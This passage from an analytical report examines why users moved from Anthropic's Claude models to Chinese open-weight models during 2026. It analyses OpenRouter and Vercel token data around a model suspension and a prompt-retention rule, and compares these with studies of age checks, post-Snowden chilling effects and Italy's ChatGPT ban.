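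Serving officials were more concerned with the Chinese companies. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying American models by training on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren and Sherman both oppose an outright ban on Chinese models, and Sherman points out that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help.

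On 24 July, 77 companies and other organisations published a letter supporting open-weight models. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face, according to PPC Land. Three days later, Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never sought a ban, and that a ban would do nothing about misuse because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

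### Whether the supply will last

Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which he expects would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of US law. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly serves this aim by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

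That could leave defenders with much older models. Suppose a new open-weight model is four to seven months behind the best closed models at release, as AISI found in July. By the time its successor arrives, it would be 10 to 13 months behind after a six-month wait, or 16 to 19 months behind after a year. This assumes that defenders rely on a single developer and that closed models keep improving at the same rate. Other Chinese companies may release models in between, and some may have enough chips inside China or obtain licences.

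The Chinese government could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. Uren cites reports that it was considering export controls on new ones, and he expects it to become less comfortable with publishing them as they get better at hacking. Neither government can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so any company or attacker that saved a copy of GLM-5.2 in June can keep using it.

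## Usage data before, during and after the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Hugging Face and the Bitcoin volunteers publicly explained why they had turned to Chinese models. Most users never explain their choices, so the main evidence about them is a change in which models they use. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, and Vercel, a cloud company that runs a similar service. Both have data from June 2026, when a government order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

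### What a token count covers

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) explains that it ranks models by tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, rather than by requests, users or spending. Token counts can diverge widely from those measures because software agents resend long histories at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* reports that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from API keys whose usage resembles a person typing. If a company keeps 50 engineers on Claude and starts an automated support agent on DeepSeek, most of its tokens could go to a Chinese model even though nobody there stopped using Claude.

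A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean lost users, because total token usage is growing quickly. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026.

OpenRouter's rankings omit much of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists the gaps: model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own premises. The last gap is the most serious here because it hides self-hosting. Before compiling the rankings, OpenRouter also removes requests that users or apps keep private, which probably excludes some of the people who care most about logging.

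OpenRouter and the model's host can still monitor any traffic that passes through OpenRouter. The rankings can therefore show users moving away from Anthropic, but not how many moved to where no one can monitor their use.

### Chinese models before June

The figures for US companies come mostly from a July 2026 CNBC report, which 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* retells in detail. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of US companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025. Their share was above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%.

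Other reports from the same year give figures near 60%, but some of them cover all OpenRouter customers worldwide. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported 61% in February, when the share among US companies had just passed 30%. Customers outside the United States presumably account for part of that difference.

The denominator accounts for more of it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 7 to 13 September, 21.8 trillion for American models and 127 trillion for the whole platform. Chinese models therefore had 48% of all traffic, or 74% of the Chinese and American totals combined. Those two totals roughly match the sums for the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's ranking at that time, so they seem to leave out all less-used models.

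By the summer, the figure for US companies was also near 60%. Fortune (2026) reported a record 58% in mid-July. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, gives the same figure but adds that the share had briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. That 63% is hard to reconcile with the peak of 46% that CNBC published on 7 July. A jump of 17 points in a week seems unlikely, so Wallstreetcn and CNBC probably define US companies or the week differently. A "record" of 58% just after a 63% week also suggests that one of those figures is an average over a longer period. The jump between the two series is therefore not reliable evidence that the suspension had an effect.

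Roughly nine-tenths of the rise in open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens seems to have happened before Anthropic introduced its retention rule on 9 June. OpenRouter's own figures put that share at 31% in the first week of December 2025 and 73% in the week of 9 November 2026. In early June, Tunguz, a venture capitalist who analyses OpenRouter's data, found that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. His method isn't identical to OpenRouter's, so the comparison is approximate.

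### What the switch saves

Price is the simplest explanation for the long rise. According to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, about 89 times as much. That gap is unusually large. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models are typically 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones.

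The price per token can exaggerate the saving from switching models. An informal blog analysis, *Quantitative Analysis*, puts GLM-5.2's token use at about 42,000, similar to Opus 4.8's, whereas GPT-5.5 used only 16,000. At those rates, switching from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would save money only if a GLM token cost less than about 38% as much as a GPT-5.5 token.

In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), four Chinese developers of open-weight models had 29% of June's tokens but under 4% of spending. Anthropic had 32% of tokens and 61% of spending, with an even larger share in coding agents and other work where mistakes have serious consequences. Many customers evidently send bulk work to a cheap model and keep difficult work on Claude. The pattern on OpenRouter had changed little by November, when closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending.

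Companies that explain their choice usually mention cost. DoorDash's technology chief, quoted by Fortune (2026), said a Moonshot model was better and cheaper. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive expects to save millions. Lindy switched in June, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make its tokens look like a response to the suspension.

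### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed their internal records. The committees concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and did not include logging or identity checks in that finding (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

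Companies that want to customise a model may also be partly motivated by privacy, since having their own copy lets them keep their data on their own machines. A Hugging Face employee told CNBC that businesses increasingly want AI that is cheaper and that they can control themselves. "Control" here could refer to prices, outages or who reads the prompts.

The investigation also found use of Chinese models that gateway data can miss. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use would not appear in the developers' revenue. It would appear in OpenRouter's rankings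 only if the traffic passed through OpenRouter.

The chairs wanted to warn against dependence on China, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that they recommended barring these models from federal contract work. They therefore had little reason to invent flattering motives for adoption. The choice of companies is a greater limitation, because the makers of two consumer platforms and a coding tool have less reason to worry about logged prompts than a penetration tester does.

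### Three weeks without Fable 5

The suspension lasted from 12 June to 1 July. It looks like a natural experiment because the order came suddenly and users had no part in it. If nothing else had happened that month, a jump in the use of Chinese models would be fairly good evidence of where people go when they lose a leading American model.

The release of GLM-5.2 complicates the experiment. Z.ai announced the model on 16 June and released its weights on 17 June, four or five days after the suspension. *Quantitative Analysis* puts the gap at one day, which makes the connection look closer than it was.

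The same post has the most detailed public figures for the period. It groups OpenRouter's models by developer and counts prompt tokens. The volumes below are its shares multiplied by its totals, except in the last column, which is the sum of its daily figures for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2.

| Period | Fable 5 | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume | GLM's stated share | GLM's volume, both versions |
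|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | Not yet released | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 9–15 June | Available until 12 June | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 16–22 June | Suspended | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | About 2.5 |
| 23–29 June | Suspended | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% | 2.3 |
| A typical week in late summer | Available | – | – | – | – | About 4.0 |

The last row uses a separate estimate from Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* of about 570 billion tokens a day for Z.ai's models. There appear to be no comparable weekly figures for Anthropic in July.

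### Errors in the informal analysis

In the post's daily table, GLM's share of traffic rose from under 2% to about 7%, counting both the older GLM-5.1 and the newer version. Its volume was slightly lower in the second week after the release than in the first. The post concludes that GLM went from zero to 6.7% of OpenRouter's traffic and took most of what Anthropic lost, but the stated shares match the daily figures only if GLM-5.1 is left out. Customers were already sending GLM-5.1 about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the post's total.

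The post's totals are also too low. It gives 24 trillion tokens for the first of these weeks and 29 trillion for the second, but Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports OpenRouter's own figures as 44.6 and 47.1 trillion. The post probably left out entire developers, because the shares of the eight it lists add up to almost exactly 100% in each of the first two weeks, which leaves no room for Alibaba, Moonshot or xAI. Counting only prompts can't explain most of the gap, since prompts make up almost all of an agent's traffic. If the post's volumes for Anthropic are about right, Anthropic's share of the whole platform was closer to 10% before the launch and 13% in launch week.

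The post treats launch week as Anthropic's normal level, which makes the later fall look worse. Anthropic's volume in the last week of June was about 23% higher than in the week before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic was growing more slowly than the platform, but it hadn't lost its earlier business. Many people who lost access to Fable 5 probably went back to Opus 4.8.

Vercel's figures are consistent with that. In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, so most of Vercel's Claude traffic had never moved to the new model. Anthropic's share of Vercel spending fell from 65% in May to about its April level in June.

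### How much of the change was displacement

Estimating the suspension's effect, even roughly, requires a guess about what would have happened without it. If GLM-5.1 had grown at the same rate as the total in the post, which rose by a third between the first and last weeks of the table, its volume would have been about 0.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June. It was actually 2.3 trillion, about 1.7 trillion more.

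If Anthropic had kept its pre-launch share of 19.1%, it would have had about 6.1 trillion tokens in that last week, 0.5 trillion more than it did. If it had kept its launch-week share of 20.7%, it would have had 1.0 trillion more.

Even if every missing Claude token went to GLM, Anthropic's former users would account for about a third to three-fifths of GLM's excess. The upper figure could be higher, because launch week included only four days of Fable 5 and its use might have kept growing. But some of the missing tokens surely went elsewhere. OpenAI's volume grew by about 0.6 trillion tokens between launch week and the last week of June, enough to account for much of the shortfall, and those users would have moved to another closed model with its own monitoring.

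Most of GLM's remaining gain seems to have come from its Chinese competitors. In the post's figures, DeepSeek's share fell from 28.9% to 22.1% over the month and Tencent's from 13.6% to 10.6%. The listed Chinese developers together had 66.8% in the first week of June and 65.8% in the last. A user who switches from DeepSeek to GLM isn't leaving a service that Anthropic or OpenAI monitors.

The suspension also didn't push Chinese models' share of traffic noticeably above its longer trend. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that the Chinese share of the traffic it tracked rose from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April 2026, or about 0.7 points a week. At that rate, the share would reach about 60% at the end of June and 65% by the third week of August, when Fortune reported a share above 60%. The comparison is loose, since the two sources may not count the same models, and it could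 easily miss a real shift of a few points.

### Interest in a new model

The excess of 1.7 trillion tokens also includes use by people who would have tried GLM-5.2 anyway. Tunguz observed that new open models are tested at large scale, and their token use then surges. Vercel's customers followed this pattern in June. By the end of GLM-5.2's first full week on Vercel, CNBC reported, its daily tokens had grown about 27 times and its number of customers about 80 times. The average customer was therefore using about a third as many tokens as at launch, which is consistent with many customers trying the model on small jobs. By the end of the month, daily tokens had grown about 50 times.

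The days between the suspension of Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.2 help to separate their effects. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on a Friday evening. On the following Monday, 15 June, GLM-5.1 received 50 billion tokens, fewer than on an average day before the suspension. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and rose to 345 billion on Wednesday before collapsing as customers moved to the new version. The surge began with the announcement rather than the suspension, though it is unclear whether people chose the older model themselves or their software fell back on it.

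This is the best evidence in the June data that the release mattered more than the suspension, but it rests on a single working day and can't rule out a combination of the two. If GLM-5.1 was too weak to replace Fable 5, displaced users might have waited for something better and switched to GLM-5.2 when it came out. They would then appear in the figures on the same day as people who were merely curious about the new model.

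### Whether users came back in July

GLM didn't lose its new traffic when Fable 5 returned, and its late-summer volume was about 70% higher than at the end of June. That would be unusual if people had only been trying it out, since most models on OpenRouter lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month (Tunguz, 2025). But the platform as a whole was also growing, and total volume doesn't show whether the people who arrived in June were still using GLM in August.

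Chinese models' share of usage among US companies fell from 63% in the first week of July to 58% in the middle of the month. Some Claude users may have come back. But the first week included the Independence Day holiday, when people take time off and automated agents on cheap models keep running, so the fall may be unrelated to Fable 5.

Users who stayed away had new reasons. Besides the stricter cyber filter, *Quantitative Analysis* lists a weekly usage cap and a change to credit-based billing after 7 July. In the developer forums it covered, people called the new terms a bait and switch. A user who kept GLM-5.2 in July could have been reacting to refusals, price, the cap or the fear of another government order.

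Newer models also kept coming out. Raffi Krikorian, technology chief at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch in mid-July. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying it "just seems snappier" than Fable. Fable 5 had been available again for two weeks by then, and he had already been using GLM-5.2 for routine work. His usage would be included in a count of tokens processed by Chinese models, but the reason he gave for switching was speed.

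### The retention rule in the same data

The 30-day retention rule took effect on the day Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic's volume on OpenRouter rose that week. The rise doesn't show that customers accepted the rule, because nobody's existing service changed and so there were no established users who might leave. Any effect would have appeared as slower adoption of Fable 5. Adoption looks quick at 22 requests per 100 on Vercel, but there was no version of Fable 5 without the rule to compare it with, and the suspension limited the data to four days.

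There was no obvious shift in usage when Anthropic relaxed the rule on 1 September either. In the week of 7 to 13 September, Chinese models' volume rose by 7.9%, and they led American models for the 20th week in a row. In November, Yicai reported that the lead had lasted 30 consecutive weeks. By both counts, the run began in the last week of April, about six weeks before the rule existed.

OpenRouter is a poor source for measuring the exemption's effect in September because the eligible companies mostly buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 on the same day as the exemption, so either could have explained even a sharp rise in Claude's traffic. In mid-September, no Claude model was in OpenRouter's top ten by tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first.

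### Why losing access differs from being logged

The suspension is a poor test of whether logging drives users away, because everyone using Fable 5 on 12 June had already accepted 30-day retention or had never had an exemption to lose. Companies that refused the retention rule, such as Microsoft for its internal tools, were not using the model and so had nothing to switch from. The June figures therefore show where users who tolerate logging go when they lose a model for another reason.

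People who object to logging would probably choose differently from people who lost access to Fable 5. Someone who has lost access can use any good model, including a rival's closed model that also keeps logs. Someone who wants fewer people to read their prompts has more reason to stay on an older Claude model under zero data retention (ZDR) or to self-host. In the usage data, staying on an older Claude model looks like loyalty to Anthropic, and self-hosting doesn't appear at all.

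A suspension also forces all users off the model at once, but it may end at any time, so some will wait instead of switching. A logging rule lets each customer decide whether to leave, and those who object have time to test a replacement and move one project at a time. A gateway might record their departure as a slow decline in usage over several months, much like the decline that cheaper competitors cause.

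### Data that could isolate logging

Anthropic could run a much better test with its own records. The June rule changed the terms only for customers with ZDR, so Anthropic could compare how quickly ZDR customers and its other business customers adopted Fable 5 after 1 July. ZDR customers tend to be more cautious, but Anthropic could account for this by comparing how quickly the two groups adopted an earlier model, such as Opus 4.8.

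Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of ZDR customers adopted Opus 4.8 within a month and 20% adopted Fable 5, compared with 60% and 55% of other customers. Adoption would have fallen by 30 points among ZDR customers and by 5 among the others, so the rule would account for roughly 25 points. The September exemption allows a second test. If retention was the obstacle, adoption should have risen among companies that received the exemption and stayed flat among similar companies that didn't. Anthropic would have to separate any effect of the exemption from that of the arrival of Fable 5.1, which both groups could use.

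This would measure how many customers held back, but not what they used instead. OpenRouter could provide part of that information, because some of its customers mark their requests as ZDR. It could publish group totals showing which models those customers used before and after 9 June, compared with everyone else. It would need to count accounts as well as tokens, so that one busy agent didn't outweigh a hundred people.

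A comparison of usage data would still miss self-hosting, which only the users themselves can report. A survey could ask security firms how much of their work they have moved to their own hardware since June, which model they moved it from, and whether they would move it back if the provider stopped storing prompts but kept the same prices and filters. Neither Anthropic nor OpenRouter appears to have published such a comparison, and no survey seems to ask the last question.

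## Evidence from age checks, surveillance and Italy's ChatGPT ban

We don't have figures from the AI companies, but research on similar events offers some guidance. US states and the UK made pornography sites check visitors' ages, and these checks resemble an AI company's identity check. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, and some people seem to have changed what they looked up as a result. Users might react similarly on learning that an AI provider logs their prompts. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 took an AI service away from people who wanted it, as did the suspension of Fable 5.

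### Age checks in US states

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors were adults, and many other states followed. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends data up to October 2024 to track searches for four terms. Two were the names of large sites: Pornhub, which complied with each state's law or left the state, and XVideos, a Czech-based site that ignored the laws. The other two were "porn" and "VPN" (virtual private network), a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

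To separate the laws' effect from national trends, the researchers estimated how many searches there would have been without the laws, using states that had no such law in force but where earlier searches had followed a similar trend. They registered their hypotheses in advance, though they later shortened the list of search terms and dropped one of the planned tests.

In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below the estimate. Searches for XVideos were 48% above it, searches for VPNs were 24% above it, and searches for "porn" were 4% above it. The team then produced 3,200 estimates by varying the dates, methods and groups of states. The direction of the change was the same in about 98% of them for each site and in 81% for VPNs.

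Less than a third of the searches Pornhub lost reappeared at XVideos, its main rival. The two percentage changes were similar in size, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. If Pornhub had started with 300 and XVideos with 100, Pornhub would have lost 153 and XVideos would have gained 48. Some of the other lost searches may have gone to other sites, since these two have only about 40% of the market.

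Searches are also only a proxy for visits. Worldwide searches for each site tracked its traffic fairly closely (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but someone with a bookmark can visit without searching. Google Trends also can't separate adults' searches from children's. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same main figures.

### Why Louisiana matters most

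In the period studied, Pornhub offered an age check only in Louisiana, where the system could confirm that someone was over 18 without passing on their name. It blocked everyone in the other states, so most of this evidence is about blocking rather than identity checks.

Searches for Pornhub in Louisiana fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 across all the states. A check that plausibly protected people's anonymity therefore reduced search interest about as much as a complete block. Some people may not have trusted the promise of anonymity, and others may not have bothered with an extra step. Only the first group was objecting to identification, but search data can't distinguish between the two.

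VPN searches, by contrast, rose by 13 points on average but by only 3 to 5 in Louisiana, where the rise soon faded. Two of the three statistical tests couldn't distinguish the Louisiana rise from chance. People seem to have looked for a workaround more often when a site shut them out than when it asked for proof of age, but this comparison relies on a single state.

### Where the browsing went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used data on individual users to measure browsing instead of searches. By then, laws in 25 states had led prominent adult sites to block local visitors. About half of the time people had spent on the top adult sites was on sites that never restricted access. Of the remaining browsing, 60% continued on the same sites through VPNs, 20% moved to sites that ignored the laws and 20% stopped.

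These results may help explain the search figures. When a Texan uses a VPN, Google can record their searches as coming from another state, so some of the searches that Lang and colleagues counted as lost may still have taken place.

VPNs are an easy way around a rule that applies in only some places. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of European age checks, reports that only one of 154 adult websites blocked both of the VPN services tested, and two more checked ages wherever the visitor appeared to be. Using a VPN also carries privacy risks, because its operator handles the user's traffic. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, warned in a 2025 paper that some VPNs, especially free ones, pose significant privacy and security risks.

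A VPN usually won't help someone avoid an AI company's identity check, because the company sets the rule itself and doesn't limit it to one country. It doesn't prevent logging either, since the provider still receives the prompts. The 30 hours that continued through VPNs therefore have no real equivalent among people who refuse to show OpenAI or Anthropic a passport. Those people have to comply, switch to another AI model or go without, and we can't tell from the browsing data how many would make each choice.

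### The UK after July 2025

In July 2025 the child-safety duties in the UK's Online Safety Act came into force, and pornography sites introduced age checks on a large scale. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts more than 69 million completed checks from July to December across 32 services, which also included social media and dating services. That was 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Many people evidently comply, but one person can complete several checks, and the total excludes anyone who left when asked for one.

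The regulator also examined traffic estimates for 58 pornography services and found that visits fell sharply at those that introduced age checks in July. Total traffic to the 17 services that never had checks was broadly stable, though 10 of them gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Ofcom attributes the fall at sites with checks to some combination of migration, people using fewer sites, and VPN use that the estimates miss.

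If all the lost visitors had moved to the sites without age checks in the sample, traffic there should have risen clearly. But Ofcom left out sites whose status was unknown or had changed, and some of those may have grown quickly. The data therefore show that some people moved, but not reliably what share.

VPN use rose quickly and then mostly fell back. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) cites Ofcom figures showing that daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. If the starting point was about 750,000, only a fifth of the increase lasted, and a measurement taken in the first week would have greatly overstated it. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* attributes its data to Apptopia, a commercial firm, and it is unclear how many of the new users were adults.

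BMG also surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government in May 2026, and 53% said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check. Most of the circumvention they reported involved simple checks, such as typing in a date of birth, so it is weak evidence of how people respond when asked for a passport. The children who had used VPNs gave more than two reasons each on average. The most common was keeping their activity private, at 30%, while 22% wanted to reach age-restricted services. A count of new VPN users would therefore include many who were not avoiding age checks.

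The type of check also seems to matter. Software that estimates age from a face accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography services Ofcom analysed, and digital identity services accounted for 2%. One provider removed the digital identity option after a week because people were abandoning the long process. Another offered five methods but no face estimation, and 55% of its completed checks estimated age from an email address. These shares partly reflect what each site offered, but they suggest that many people prefer a check that doesn't require a document. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for documents, so their checks may put off more people than the typical British age check.

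### Reading less after Snowden

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid a lawful activity because they know or suspect that someone is watching. The activity stops, whereas in displacement it moves elsewhere. Among legal scholars, Frederick Schauer traced chilling effects mainly to unclear laws and the fear of punishment, while Daniel Solove emphasised other fears, such as embarrassing disclosures or being officially labelled deviant. Solove's account seems to better fit an honest security researcher, who has broken no law but could be harmed by a mistaken flag or a leak.

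Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this among readers of English Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and car bombs, based on a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend to the months before the June 2013 disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the break between them.

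Views of these articles dropped immediately by more than 30%, or by just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so roughly 10 percentage points of the smaller drop were specific to these articles.

Penney also argues that the effect lasted. When the Hamas article is excluded, monthly views grew by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. The change in trend was not statistically significant when the article was included. There is a good case for excluding an article whose views were distorted by war, but the evidence for a long-term effect is fairly weak because it depends on that exclusion.

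The size of the immediate effect is uncertain too. Penney compared 30 of the most privacy-sensitive articles with articles about US security agencies and related subjects. In one version of the analysis, the privacy-sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views and the comparison articles lost 19%. Penney describes the 19% drop as statistically insignificant in his text but marks it as significant in his table. After he corrected for each month's figure depending on the previous one, the losses were 25% and 7%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 7 or 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Articles on infrastructure, another comparison group, lost only about 2%, which supports his interpretation.

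The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased reading about terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look steeper. Penney also had no data on where readers lived or whether they found the same information on another site. Some of the apparent chilling effect could have been readers switching to other sites.

### Google searches after Snowden

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Independent raters scored the terms for privacy sensitivity. According to Penney, the study found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

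Some press coverage claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration". The blog described a small but definite change in the United States that didn't appear in the other countries. A later version of Marthews and Tucker's paper, which Penney quotes, did report a longer-run effect on users abroad. Marthews and Tucker suggested that some of these users might switch to search engines outside the United States, but they didn't measure this.

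A similar effect among AI users would be easy to miss. Suppose a maintainer keeps using Claude for routine code but stops describing unpublished flaws to it because conversations are logged. Anthropic would still count that person as a customer, and nobody would have moved to an unmonitored model, but the maintainer might search for flaws by hand and find fewer of them.

The Snowden disclosures are still an imperfect guide. They exposed secret government surveillance, whereas Anthropic announced its retention rule openly, which should make the reaction milder. But a prompt can reveal much more than reading an encyclopedia article does, including a client's passwords.

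### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and the service returned at the end of the month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries. They subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in Italy and estimated that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered.

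They also found more Google searches for ways around the block and more use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Their explanation was that people found workarounds quickly but lost working time doing so.

Later research suggests that the halving is a poor general estimate. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users. During the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. Its search data show that interest in VPNs rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards.

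Workarounds make the effect of losing ChatGPT harder to measure, because people who kept using it are still counted as affected by the ban. If 30% of the affected programmers got around the block and lost no output, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 12.4% among the rest. *Beyond Code* uses only the first week for its 8.7% estimate to limit this problem, but guides to getting around the ban were circulating almost immediately.

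GitHub Copilot, which also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout the ban, so some programmers could have switched to another monitored tool. None of these studies appears to have measured which AI tools they used instead, so the studies are better evidence that the ban disrupted work than that it moved users to other tools.

The ban also came when ChatGPT was about four months old and open-weight models were far weaker than today's. A programmer who loses a leading model in 2026 can switch to a rival's model or to Kimi K3, so a similar ban would probably reduce output less and move more people to other models. A VPN helped in Italy only because OpenAI was still serving other countries, so it would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

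### How far the results apply to security researchers

| Evidence | Closest equivalent for AI users | What it shows about where people went |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's age checks | Identity check | More searches for an unchecked rival |
| Age checks in the UK | Identity check | Gains at some unchecked sites, no reliable share |
| Pornhub's withdrawal from other states | Loss of access | Mostly back to the same sites by VPN |
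| Wikipedia and Google after Snowden | Logging | Nothing |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Loss of access | More use of workarounds, substitutes unmeasured |

The age-check studies probably overstate how readily a security researcher would leave Claude. One free pornography site is a close substitute for another, and switching takes seconds. A researcher who switches to an open-weight model may get weaker results on difficult work and may have to pay for a server. Many AI customers have also already given the company their name and card details, so an identity check reveals less new information about them than it would about an anonymous website visitor.

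However, many security researchers can run a model on their own hardware, while most people in these studies couldn't have built their own replacement for the service. The few researchers who do stop using an AI company's service may therefore be more likely than ordinary users to switch to an unmonitored model.

Employers further complicate the comparison. Someone browsing at home decides alone whether to show ID, but a penetration tester's firm may choose the tools, and its clients may restrict them. A security chief can move 200 people off a logged service at once, or keep them on it even if half of them dislike it, so a percentage based on private individuals' choices can't predict how many of these workers will switch.

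Someone who feels uneasy about reading an article on car bombs can easily skip it, but a security tester with a report due still has to finish the work. Among security researchers, the chilling effect may therefore appear as more manual work and vaguer prompts. There are also too few researchers for Google Trends to detect a change in their behaviour.

The evidence suggests that logging would modestly reduce sensitive activity, perhaps by 5% to 10% if the Snowden estimates carried over. Neither study followed people to other services, so the evidence doesn't show how many would switch. The results from Louisiana and the UK give good reason to expect substantial avoidance of identity checks, but they don't show how much of it comes from people disliking identification and how much from impatience with an extra step. The evidence on loss of access is the strongest of the three, and it shows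 that people often go to some trouble to keep using the service they already had.
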